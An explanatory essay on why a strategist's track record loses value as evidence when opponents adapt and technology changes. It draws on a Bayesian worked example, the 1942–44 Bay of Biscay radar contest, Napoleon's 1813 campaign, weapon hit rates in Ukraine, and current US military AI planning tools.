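# Why a strategist's track record goes stale when opponents adapt and technology changes

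## What a track record tells us about a strategist

A strategist is a person or an AI system that decides where to fight in a campaign or war, what forces to use, in what order, and when to stop. A strategist's track record is the observed results of past decisions, together with the opponents and conditions behind those results. Governments promote generals based on such records, and anyone deciding how far to trust an AI system with a campaign would want to see one.

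A track record describes past contests. Afterward, the opponents who lost look for the reason, new equipment arrives, and the strategist changes too, especially if the strategist is software. In business and games too, a method that won for years can stop winning with little warning, while the old wins remain in the record.

### Why past results count as evidence

A win is evidence of skill because skilled commanders win more often than ordinary ones, and the larger that difference, the stronger the evidence. Suppose that one commander in ten is strong and wins 80 per cent of campaigns, while the rest win 50 per cent. An invented commander, General Maren, wins five campaigns in a row against the same neighbour. A strong commander would do this about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵) and an ordinary one about 3 per cent (0.5⁵), so a strong commander is roughly ten times as likely to have such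 a run. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by that ratio, which raises the chance that Maren is strong from 10 per cent to about 54 per cent. Maren's chance of winning a sixth campaign against that neighbour rises from 53 per cent, the figure for a commander picked at random, to 66 per cent.

Five straight victories therefore leave it close to an even bet whether she is one of the strong ones. Even that estimate depends on an easily overlooked assumption called stationarity, which is that past and future contests come from the same conditions. The calculation uses the same 0.8 for every campaign, including the sixth.

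Maren's sixth campaign might instead be against a new enemy. She won the first five by cutting the one railway that fed her neighbour's army, but the new enemy draws its supplies from hundreds of small depots. Her wins may have come from a gift for finding an opponent's weak point or from practice at cutting railways. Which of these is true determines the transfer, the degree to which success against one opponent or in one era predicts success against a different opponent or in a different era. The forecast stays at 66 per cent with full transfer and returns to 53 with none, so someone who thinks the two equally likely should say about 60.

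The forecast for Maren never falls below the forecast for a stranger. A record goes stale when it loses value as evidence about present performance, which makes the forecast more uncertain but doesn't necessarily mean she will perform worse. She may be better against depots than she ever was against railways. An argument that her old successes will hurt her needs some further reason, such as an army so practised in the old method that it refuses to learn another.

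The same problem is well known in machine learning. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews AI systems that support commanders' decisions and warns that they are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those they learned in. Models that had been good at predicting shopping trends, traffic and supply chains, for example, began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Similarly, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia. The paper proposes testing a system under varied conditions and telling its users where it does badly. It is harder to test a general this way, or to test for a war that has not happened yet.

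### What can change before the next war

A new enemy can replace the old one, as happened to Maren, or the old one can learn, as the neighbour could by building a second railway. An opponent can also deliberately manipulate the data an AI system receives, whereas weather departs from a forecaster's data without intent. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes adversaries who flood a decision-support system with inputs that are false or fit no pattern. The War on the Rocks commentary *The Machine Staff* adds decoy formations and spoofed signals, which require no access to the software.

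Technology can change for everyone at once, even while both commanders keep their habits. If cheap drones let any army watch its railways day and night, Maren's raiders can no longer reach them unseen, even though the neighbour has learned nothing from its defeats.

The third source of change is the strategist. A human commander grows older, loses trusted staff officers or becomes cautious, mostly gradually. An AI system can change overnight when its developers retrain or replace it, and it may keep the same name. US Army Cyber Command already uses and retrains AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command monitors the agents' performance, retrains them when necessary and gives them more autonomy as they demonstrate what they can do. For now,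 a human remains in the loop on all of the work. The command is using the agents' track records to decide how much autonomy to give them, but retraining can change an agent after it has earned a wider role, so its earlier record may not quite describe the current agent.

### A stale record and a short one

A track record can be a weak guide because it has too few results or because it is out of date. A commander with 60 wins in 100 contests and another with 3 wins in 5 have the same winning rate, but the statistical margin (one standard error) is about 5 percentage points for the first and about 22 for the second. If conditions hold, the long record is a much better guide. But if all hundred contests took place before the enemy bought modern air defences, the long record measures a winning rate in a situation that no longer exists. Another hundred results from the same years would narrow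 the margin, but only new results would bring the record up to date. Five contests from last month against the present enemy leave plenty of doubt about the commander's winning rate, but they do measure the current one.

Even a long and recent record would leave some uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that it lands heads half the time, but knowing this doesn't help predict the next toss.

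### Device, tactic, method, judgement

It also matters what the record covers. Maren's device is the explosive charge that breaks the rail, and her tactic is the night raid that puts it there. Her operational method, the way she links many actions into a campaign, is to starve an army instead of meeting it in the field. Her strategic judgement covers whether to fight the neighbour at all and when to offer peace. A single victory counts towards her record in all four.

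Skill at the lower levels may go out of date faster. An enemy can defeat an explosive charge with a better fuse detector, or a raid with more sentries, whereas judging when a government will tire of a war depends on things that change slowly. This is only a tendency, because new technology can make a whole operational method obsolete at once, and some low-level methods last, such as digging with spades.

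Success at one level of war, such as winning a battle, need not carry over to the next. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on Project Agincourt, the team setting up an American four-star headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems. The headquarters is due to start operating in October 2027. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named the project after the battle of 1415, in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat a French force in armour. Vincent notes that Hegseth did not mention that France eventually won the war, around 1453.

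Results are also much easier to judge for low-level tasks than for strategy. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, contrasts a classifier, which labels objects in sensor data, with a system that writes plans. When a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the data, so it makes sense in principle to base trust on past performance. Nobody can know beforehand whether a plan will work, and even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and one based on a spurious correlation can succeed. Pfaff goes on to argue for judging how well people and machines together fit their environment, but the point about plans doesn't depend on that proposal. Strategic judgement may keep its value longest, but strategy is also where results are fewest and most open to dispute.

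### How far AI has come in military planning

An AI strategist would be an AI system that chooses how to use forces in a campaign or war. Drone autopilots and classifiers do not qualify. A system that drafts plans for a commander comes closer because it shapes the choice, but the commander still makes it. As of 2026, the publicly known American programmes have reached roughly this point.

The clearest case is Agent Network, which the Department of War (the US Department of Defense under its newer name) lists among the seven leading projects of its AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the project's scope as campaign planning through execution. The department's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (June 2026), describes agents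 that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It also states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* also describes agents that recommend courses of action under human supervision. These are statements of intent from the launch, so they establish what the system is for but not how well it works.

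Better evidence on performance comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, in which AI tools and human staff drew up plans for military problems. In the second experiment, the AI tools produced attack plans about 400 times faster than the staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the plans would work. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that in the third experiment the AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

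Anyone who judged AI planners by the second experiment would have been too pessimistic about the best tool in the third, a few months later. A stale track record can therefore also understate what current tools can do, though the experiments do not measure a rate of improvement because their tools and tasks differed. The good result also did not settle how reliable AI planners are in general. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted it with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

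The 97 per cent score is recent but rests on little evidence. The exercise lasted two weeks, and War on the Rocks points out that the best tool came from a single vendor that had cleaned and translated the data before the software was given the problem. The scenario was a simulation, and human operators entered the effects of weather by hand. One participating officer told Henley that some of the outputs were about 80 per cent solutions, good as a starting point. Most importantly, "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces, so the score did not measure whether the plan would beat an enemy who anticipated it.

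Militaries also use AI in war, below the level of strategy. The Maven Smart System, a platform that merges intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and other data for commanders, became available to every US Marine Corps command in October 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports officials' claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of an operation there, or about one every three minutes. Commanders formally keep their authority, but the pace raises doubts about how much checking takes place. Critics made this complaint at a Washington hearing covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Using AI this way also makes a track record harder to interpret, because when a person chooses from a machine's list, the result depends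 on both, and a string of successes does not show how either would have done alone.

U.S. federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that Marine Corps guidance applies the new term to the same technologies as before.

### Rare wars and old evidence

A weather forecaster gets a result every day. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with uprisings, of which there are at most a few hundred on record to learn from. Any one strategist has far fewer campaigns than that, and adds none between wars. If a country's wars come fifteen years apart, its newest evidence is fifteen years old when the next one starts, and opponents and technology have had all that time to change.

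Some institutions require recent experience. ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms* describes new teaching posts at American staff and war colleges that are open only to officers who completed an operational command within the previous 24 months. This rule is blunt, because experience could instead be discounted gradually as it ages, and a peacetime command presumably satisfies it.

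Exercises and simulations can supply fresh results against a stand-in for the enemy. Probasco and colleagues caution that simulated data are useful only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. Accuracy is much easier to achieve for a missile, whose physics engineers understand and can test, than for human decisions. Few of the tactical and operational models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. Yet developers have little else to work with. Kunertova observes that military AI models are trained mostly on synthetic data or data from earlier conflicts, which may not fit the current one.

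The gap between wars would matter even more for an AI strategist. If its developers replaced it once a year, they would go through about fifteen versions before the next war, and the version in use when that war began would have no war record of its own.

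## How opponents wear down a method that works

General Maren's neighbour can protect itself by building a second railway, but its officers first have to work out that the railway was the problem. Opponent adaptation means the changes an opponent makes in response to a method it has faced. Adaptation takes time, and until it is complete the old record remains a fair guide. Often the side with the successful method then changes it, and the opponent has to find another way to counter it. This repeated sequence is called the countermeasure cycle.

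### From losses to an answer

People on the losing side respond by noticing the losses, diagnosing the cause, developing a countermeasure, producing it in quantity and training others to use it.

A change takes longest to notice when results are rare. In the Second World War, an aircraft crew looking for submarines could fly for hundreds of hours, spread over six months or more, before sighting one, according to *Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951), a textbook that grew out of wartime analysis for the US Navy. With so few sightings, it is hard to tell a real change from bad luck. Frightening attacks get attention sooner, even when they cause few losses.

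Opponents diagnose a method faster if they capture the equipment it uses, and more slowly if their losses have a plausible but wrong explanation. The task is even easier for opponents who have a copy of an AI player, because they can search the copy for weaknesses without losing anything.

Developing a countermeasure is quick when engineers can adapt a device they already have, and slow when they need new technology. Production time then grows in proportion to the number of ships or units that need the device. A change of tactics requires no production, and a commander can order it by radio. Training includes persuading people to trust the new device, though some never come to trust it.

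An opponent with good intelligence can start on these steps before its first loss. The Allies learned from spies and prisoners about a German torpedo that steered towards propeller noise. A laboratory built a copy of its control head from estimated specifications, and analysts calculated that a loud noisemaker towed behind a ship would draw the torpedo away. They had nearly finished testing when the torpedo entered service. It sank a few destroyers that had not yet received the noisemaker, but Morse and Kimball report that it hit none that towed one as instructed.

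### Response lag and the interval between changes

The response lag, L, is the time from when one side first uses a method until its opponent has widely fielded an effective countermeasure. M is the time between the first side's changes to its method. If M is shorter than L, the opponent is still working on a countermeasure to the old version when the new one arrives, so the first side keeps its advantage. If M is longer, the method works fully for L months and then poorly for the remaining M − L months.

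Suppose the countermeasure cuts the method's effect to a fraction c of what it was. When M is longer than L, the average effect over a whole cycle, as a share of the full effect, is

(L + c(M − L)) / M.

Suppose opponents take six months to counter a method, and their countermeasure leaves it with a fifth of its effect. A side that changes its method every five months always keeps the full effect. A side that changes once a year averages 60 per cent of the full effect, and one that changes every two years averages 40 per cent.

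This assumes that each change defeats the existing countermeasure, which a cosmetic change would not do. It also ignores the fact that the first side's own crews have to learn every new version. L can also shrink as the opponent gets practice. Drone and jamming crews in Ukraine have gone through the cycle much faster than navies and air forces did in the 1940s.

If L and M both become very short, each side can switch as soon as it sees what the other is doing. Morse and Kimball treat this as a game in which the enemy chooses whether to use a measure and the defender chooses whether to use a countermeasure. In the hard case, the countermeasure hurts the defender when the measure is absent, and the measure hurts the enemy when the countermeasure is present. Any predictable choice then gives the other side an opening, so the safest course for both is to choose at random in certain proportions.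 In their worked example, the enemy uses its measure a quarter of the time and the defender uses its countermeasure half the time. A long record of such an opponent's choices would reveal the proportions but would not help predict the next choice.

McCue (1990) argues in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* that a sequence of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. A side gets such a sequence by keeping M below L. The belief that a method is pointless if the enemy will soon counter it is what McCue calls the fallacy of the second-to-last move. His evidence comes from the U-boat campaign in the Bay of Biscay.

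### Radar in the Bay of Biscay, 1942 to 1944

German submarines, or U-boats, crossed the Bay of Biscay from ports in occupied France to reach the Atlantic convoys. They had to surface on the way to recharge their batteries, and British aircraft hunted them when they did. By the end of 1941, U-boat crews had learned to surface at night. British metre-wave radar could find a surfaced boat in the dark but lost it in the last mile of the aircraft's approach, so from June 1942 some bombers carried a powerful searchlight called the Leigh Light.

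The night attacks involved few aircraft but damaged morale so badly that the Germans could not overlook the problem, and they quickly found an answer. In the spring German technicians had taken a metre-wave radar set from a bomber that crashed in Tunisia. They adapted an existing French receiver, Metox, to pick up the radar's signal and give the crew time to dive. Such a receiver has an advantage because the signal only has to reach the submarine, whereas the radar needs an echo strong enough to return. McCue's chronology dates the fitting of Metox from July to December, though his text puts its first use in September. Boats without a receiver could cross with boats that had one.

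L was therefore about six months, and the effect on sightings was clear after four. In February 1943 the British began to fit centimetric radar, which had a wavelength of about 10 centimetres that Metox could not detect. M was therefore about eight months, longer than L, so the British spent the winter using a radar that the U-boats could detect.

The effect appears in what Morse and Kimball call the operational sweep rate. Analysts divide sightings by the hours flown and by the density of U-boats in the area. This gives the square miles per hour that a perfect searcher would have had to cover to find as many boats. McCue gives the sightings, the hours and, from the German commander's war diary, the number of U-boats present. Those figures produce the following rates for a Bay of 130,000 square miles.

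| Month | State of the contest | Sightings | Hours flown | Average U-boats present | Sweep rate (sq. miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Metre-wave radar with searchlights | 37 | 3,200 | 5.35 | 281 |
| October 1942 | Metox spreading | 18 | 4,100 | 9.39 | 61 |
| January 1943 | Metox fully fitted | 10 | 3,130 | 6.77 | 61 |
| May 1943 | Centimetric radar fully fitted | 98 | 5,350 | 11.35 | 210 |
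| August 1943 | U-boats staying submerged | 7 | 7,000 | 5.52 | 24 |
| November 1943 | First weak centimetric receivers | 7 | 7,000 | 8.30 | 16 |

Between August and October 1942 the rate fell to about a fifth. An average of the two months would have described neither. Morse and Kimball warn against pooling data from before and after a change in enemy tactics, even though separating the data leaves smaller samples.

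Centimetric radar lasted longer because the Germans took months to work out how aircraft were finding their U-boats. Their air force recovered a set from a bomber that crashed at Rotterdam in early 1943, and its scientists soon identified it, but the news did not reach the navy until September. Morse and Kimball could explain the delay only by terrible liaison between the two services. Meanwhile, the navy suspected an infrared detector and tried special paints, which McCue reports made the boats easier for radar to find. It then blamed its Metox receivers, which gave off radio waves. A British prisoner supported this theory by claiming that aircraft homed in on Metox, and in August Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered crews to stop using it. The Germans had tried a receiver for the right waveband in May, but it was so insensitive that it detected nothing, and they took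 this as evidence that no such radar was in use. An improved version was marginally effective from October, and effective receivers arrived in April 1944, fourteen months after the British began fitting the radar.

Yet the sweep rate collapsed in August 1943, long before that. Sternhell and Thorndike (1946), in *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, attribute most of the drop in the Allied air effort's results to U-boats staying underwater as much as they could. The tactic required no new equipment and no correct diagnosis, but it made crossings much slower. According to figures McCue takes from the same wartime study, a crossing with 21 hours on the surface took 42 hours in all, while one with 13 hours on the surface took 125. So L was about five or six months for a tactical answer that slowed the U-boats and fourteen months for a good technical one.

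These swings have other possible causes. The British introduced new equipment in spring and the Germans answered in autumn, so the changing length of the days could have produced a similar pattern. McCue adjusted the figures for the season in two ways, and large changes still lined up with the new equipment and tactics. Codebreaking is harder to adjust for. The Allies could read U-boat messages for most of 1943 but not for most of 1942, which may explain part of the recovery credited to centimetric radar. Faster aircraft would also raise a rate measured per hour. McCue quotes C. H. Waddington, who worked in British operational research during the war, on the need to count miles flown in the area instead of hours.

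It is also unclear how Metox had its effect. Sternhell and Thorndike compared aircraft with and without radar near Trinidad from August 1942 to January 1943. Those with radar had nearly twice the sweep rate, 241 against 127, which suggested that Metox had little effect there. Sternhell and Thorndike think that the searchlights may have scared U-boats in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and that Metox gave crews the confidence to surface at night again. The Trinidad evidence is less clear than the totals suggest, because the advantage of radar had almost gone by December and January, as one would expect if receivers were spreading. However, the radar aircraft made only two contacts in each of those months.

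The Allies also nearly defeated their own radar. When they heard about the German centimetric receiver in December 1943, several squadrons switched their sets off. Morse and Kimball estimate that reactions like this made the aircraft two or three times less effective before the receiver was enough of a threat to justify them. Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that the receiver reduced night sightings in the Bay by at most 69 per cent, and guess that it reduced sightings across all areas and times of day by 25 to 50 per cent. Even then, radar usually found several times as many U-boats as crews could by eye. Morse and Kimball's remedy was to keep trying both tactics and shift effort according to the results. A tactic that was very probably worse would still get about a tenth of the trials, so that the analysts would notice if the enemy changed again.

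By 1944 the Germans were responding faster. When a bomber with 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin in January, they started developing a receiver at once, guessing that the Allies would use the same wavelength against submarines. They began installing it in late spring, before such radar had achieved much at sea.

### Luttwak's paradox

The more a method hurts an opponent, the more reason the opponent has to stop it. The military theorist Luttwak (2002) makes this point in *Strategy* as part of his argument that a paradoxical logic runs through all of strategy, from combat tactics to relations between states. He writes that a course of action "cannot persist indefinitely" and tends to evolve into its opposite unless something outweighs this logic (quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*).

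By the same argument, a striking technological advance gives only a brief advantage, because opponents concentrate on countering it. *The Logic of War and Peace*, a review of the book on Defense.info, concludes that less remarkable equipment keeps its modest usefulness for longer. Another review, in Hungarian Conservative, describes how an enemy that concentrates on neutralising a feared weapon can end up with no countermeasure to a secondary one, which then does serious damage.

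Whether a modest device is worth more than a brilliant one depends on how long the war lasts. A brilliant device might destroy ten enemy vehicles a month for six months, then one a month once it is countered, while a modest device destroys four a month and nobody bothers to counter it. After a year the brilliant device leads by 66 vehicles to 48. The two are level at eighteen months, and after two years the modest device leads by 96 to 78. If the countered device still destroyed four a month, the modest one would never catch up.

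The Bay of Biscay campaign supports the claim that success brings a reaction. A few searchlight aircraft prompted a hurried German programme within weeks. McCue also estimated the average effect of an innovation by either side and found that it disappeared after one or two months and then briefly reversed. His estimate is suggestive at best, because he had about two years of monthly data and counted every innovation as equally important. The campaign gives less support to the claim about modest equipment. Looking out of the window was the modest method, and no receiver could counter it, but centimetric radar remained better even after the Germans could detect it.

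Some opponents keep losing without finding an answer. In mid-1943 the German navy was trying hard to respond to its losses but had the wrong explanation for them. Secrecy can prolong such a mistake, as it did when the Allies hid their codebreaking. The Germans strengthened their cipher machine, but the Allies kept reading many of its messages and in 1943 used them to sink the tanker submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea.

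An opponent may also understand the problem but be unable to fix it in time. Replacing experienced pilots, for example, takes much longer than fitting a radio receiver. Morse and Kimball report that through 1943 and 1944, American fighter pilots in the Pacific kept shooting down about ten Japanese fighters for each one they lost. They consider longer American training a very considerable factor, though nobody had yet studied its effect thoroughly. British figures suggest why such an advantage might reinforce itself. A pilot's chance of being shot down was about a third as high in the sixth combat as in the first, so a side that loses most of its new pilots has few who live long enough to become hard to beat.

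Finally, an opponent may know how to counter a method but choose not to, because the countermeasure can do more harm than the losses it prevents. A U-boat that stayed submerged was safer, but it spent days crossing the Bay that it could have spent attacking convoys. A commander might reasonably accept some losses to avoid that delay, and the British method would then keep working.

So Luttwak's argument is a good reason to expect opponents to react, but it is little help in predicting when they will succeed. A strategist's past victories lose value sooner if the losers could see what beat them and had the means to do something about it.

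### Which battles opponents offer

An opponent can also adapt to a person. In 1813 Russia, Prussia and Sweden, soon joined by Austria, were at war with Napoleon, and they knew from long experience how dangerous he was in battle. Under the Trachenberg Plan, named after the Silesian town where they met that July, an army facing Napoleon in person would fall back while the others attacked the forces under his marshals.

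In August and September allied armies defeated Marshal Oudinot at Grossbeeren, Marshal Macdonald at the Katzbach river and Marshal Ney at Dennewitz. But when the main allied army fought Napoleon himself, at Dresden in late August, it lost. In October the allies combined their armies at Leipzig, where they heavily outnumbered him, and won.

The plan changed which battles Napoleon got to fight without making him a worse general, and his enemies adopted it because of his earlier victories. Anyone forecasting from his winning rate would have assumed that his enemies would go on offering battle as before.

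The same could happen to Maren with no change in her ability. Suppose she wins 90 per cent of her battles on open ground and 50 per cent in the mountains. If eight of her first ten battles are on open ground and two are in the mountains, she can expect to win about eight. Her enemies notice and retreat to the mountains whenever she approaches, so she can expect to win five of the next ten. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that her ability had declined.

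Selection can also make a strategist look better than she is. If every army that can escape Maren does so, she fights only those that are trapped or badly led, and her win rate rises. Readers can't tell whether this has happened from the number of wins alone, so the record has to include where each battle took place, who chose to fight it and, if possible, which battles the enemy declined.

Morse and Kimball found a similar problem in the records of American antisubmarine patrols. In one coastal region, three-quarters of the flying took place close to shore and less than 1 per cent in the outermost zone. An hour of flying in the outer zone produced about ten times as many sightings as an hour close to shore. Most sightings were still close to shore, so a commander who looked only at the totals might have sent even more aircraft there. U-boats rarely came near the coast, perhaps because of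 all the aircraft, and kept well submerged when they did. After the patrols moved outwards, the U-boats there became more cautious and the outer zone's advantage shrank to about three times. The tenfold figure was correct for U-boats that had seldom met an aircraft so far out.

A method's effect is hardest to measure when opponents respond by avoiding contact. Morse and Kimball regard forcing U-boats to travel underwater as one of the most important results of Allied radar, because a submerged boat was slow and nearly blind. It was also very hard to sight. In August 1943, aircrews over the Bay of Biscay flew 7,000 hours and made seven sightings, a count that leaves out the time U-boats lost by hiding from them.

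## How fast methods have lost their effect in Ukraine

In the Bay of Biscay, each side took months to counter the other's new equipment. In the war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some methods have lost most of their effect within weeks, but the general form of the fighting has barely changed for years.

Most of the figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to shape them. Officials who want allies to improve a weapon benefit from reporting that it fails badly, while an air force that wants to reassure the public benefits from reporting that it shoots down most attackers. These biases run in opposite directions, so no single correction would remove both.

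### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself towards its target. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, the shell tracks its own movements and uses GPS satellite signals to correct its estimate of its position. Its use of GPS exposed it to electronic warfare (jamming, faking or intercepting radio, radar and satellite-navigation signals, and protecting against these). According to Kyiv Post, a jammer can drown out the satellite signals with noise, or send false ones that make the shell miscalculate its position and steer off course.

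Two confidential Ukrainian reports examined how American guided weapons had performed. The Washington Post revealed them in 2024, and The New York Times then saw one and was told about the other. According to Kyiv Post, the Excalibur figures cover nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit their targets fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August.

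Daniel Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a much faster decline to the US Congress. He testified that 70 per cent of Excalibur shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but 6 per cent did after six weeks (Patt, 2024, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*).

The two accounts are easier to compare as halving times. If the hit rate falls by the same proportion every week, the time it takes to fall by half is

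halving time = elapsed time / log₂(starting rate / final rate).

The halving time is about 2.2 months for the Ukrainian figures (7 months divided by 3.2) and about 12 days for Patt's (6 weeks divided by 3.5). Two points cannot show whether the decline was this smooth, so a halving time describes the average speed of a past decline and does not forecast the next one.

The accounts may differ because they describe different places. Patt credits his examples to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, but gives no dates, location or number of shells, so the figures may come from one part of the front. If Russian jammers reached three fronts at intervals of two and a half months, and the hit rate on each front collapsed within six weeks of their arrival, the average across all three would take six and a half months to fall, even though no crew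 saw a slow decline. This explanation fits the account of an artillery commander in the Donetsk region, quoted by Kyiv Post, who said his unit had given up on Excalibur in early 2023, around the time the Ukrainian reports put the average hit rate above 50 per cent. Units that gave up also stopped contributing results, so the later averages would rest on crews for whom the shell still worked, which would make the decline look slower than it was.

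Patt was also arguing that the US military should update its software faster, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. The figures from nearly 3,000 shells better represent Ukraine as a whole.

Even those figures are less reliable for the later months. The assessment relied on direct visual observation, and The Washington Post reports that crews fired far fewer shells in those months and that many landed unobserved. If the true rate in August was 12 per cent, twice the reported rate, the halving time would be about 3.2 months.

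Cost figures provide another check on the hit rate. Kyiv Post reports that the cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August, and that at worst one shell in 19 hit. These figures imply a price of about $100,000 a shell. At that price, the January cost would mean that one shell in three hit, well below 55 per cent. From that starting point, the hit rate would have halved about every 2.6 months. The decline is fast under all of these adjustments.

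Jamming may not have caused all of the decline. Kyiv Post points out that the published accounts do not define a hit, and that a wrong target position or height would also make a shell miss. It adds that crews may have skipped some of the laborious calculations the shell requires. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and The Washington Post could not establish why.

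### What the earlier tests had covered

Excalibur had an excellent record before it reached Ukraine. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), reports that the shell was 97 per cent reliable in a trial in Arizona in early 2014. That figure is not comparable with the 6 per cent from August 2023, because reliability measures whether a shell works as it should when fired, and a working shell can still miss if a jammer misleads it or the crew enters the wrong coordinates. The trial's accuracy results are closer to a hit rate. The median miss across all the shells was 2.0 metres, within the Army's requirement of 10 metres.

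The testers also considered GPS jamming, and DOT&E states that the shell achieved the required accuracy with or without it. But the summary does not describe the jammers, and a test in 2014 could not include whatever Russia would field nine years later. The median miss distance also gives little information about the worst shots, since up to half of the shells can land any distance beyond it.

DOT&E had also reviewed Army combat reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, where American units used earlier versions of the Excalibur shell effectively in towns and cities. However, as The Washington Post notes, nobody had used such Western weapons against an enemy with Russia's ability to jam GPS. Excalibur's record, which included a jamming test and years of combat, was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against Russia.

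A weapon can also regain its effect. JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, surprised the Russians when Ukraine introduced it in February 2023. Its hit rate dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by more than a kilometre. In May the Americans delivered a version that resisted jamming better. The Russians increased their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. Even so, The Washington Post reports that JDAM's hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year. By contrast, Ukrainian officials said that Washington stopped supplying the Excalibur shell.

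A smaller bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target almost 90 per cent of the time. But that figure covers at most about five months, because Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and the last assessment dates from April 2024. The officials expected weapons that were working then to become much less effective within a year. They also asked for old unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area and that GPS jamming cannot affect. This fits Luttwak's argument that less remarkable equipment stays useful longer.

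Officials' statements varied more than the measurements did. One senior officer told The Washington Post that jamming had made rockets from the American HIMARS launcher completely ineffective. According to the same article, Kyiv still considered them effective, although jamming could push them 15 metres or more off target.

### Jet-powered drones

Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities with Iranian propeller-driven drones in 2022 and later built its own version, the Geran-2, which flies at up to about 185 kilometres per hour. Ukraine's most successful defence was the interceptor drone, a cheap aircraft that an operator steers into the attacking drone. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) traces these interceptors to a state competition in April 2024 for a drone that could engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometres per hour. In May 2026 Russia launched more propeller-driven drones than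 in any other month, and Ukraine's interception rate peaked at around 95 per cent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

Anyone judging Ukraine's air defences that month had thousands of recent results to go on. Russia then introduced the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5, which can reach 500 and 600 kilometres per hour. *With Kyiv's air defense crews* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes a unit near Kyiv whose interceptors reach about 320. The head of an air defence company estimated that ground crews had about a minute to fire at the older drones and have six seconds to fire at the jets.

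That estimate appears in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, which puts the number of jet-powered drones launched at roughly 350 in June and 2,800 in August. *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026) gives 1,500 for July. CursDeGuvernare's *Cum își modernizează Rusia flota de drone* (2026), a Romanian article, cites a Ukrainian colonel who counted about 180 jet-powered attack drones in all of 2025 and about 1,400 between January and early June 2026. If the counts are comparable, Russia was launching about 280 a month in the spring, so the number rose only slightly in June before the large increase in July.

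Ukraine had some warning. In 2025, a Defence Ministry institution that examines Russian wreckage acquired an intact jet-powered Geran-3 that had run out of fuel and landed in sand. The drone carried a camera and a modem through which drones can relay video and commands to one another. The researchers explained in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) that fitting a part to a few drones is far from producing it at scale, and that one recovered aircraft could not show whether Russia would build thousands.

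Accounts differ on how well Ukraine used this warning. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* blames political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. An engineer told The Kyiv Independent that the jets' slow introduction had given his team time to build faster prototypes. Both could be true, because prototypes can't protect people until factories produce them in quantity.

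Of the months for which the published counts allow an estimate, August had the lowest interception rate for jet-powered Shaheds. The Air Force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, put the rate at around 60 per cent, but it appears to have been lower. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepts 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) gives the Air Force's total of 1,460 destroyed, which is 52 per cent of the 2,800 launched. If the 2,800 also include the Banderol, a small jet-powered weapon that the Air Force counts separately, the rate is 56 per cent. The launches and losses come from different sources because the Air Force stopped publishing the number of launches on 11 August, when interception rates were visibly falling, as CursDeGuvernare reports. July's rate may have been lower than August's, but it can't be estimated because the Air Force's total for that month, in *Ukraine’s air defence forces destroyed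 over 5,300 aerial targets and 48,000 drones* (2026), combines the jets with the older drones.

Defence24's figure is far lower, at 10 per cent, but it counts only the jets that interceptor drones brought down, not those shot down by aircraft, missiles and guns.

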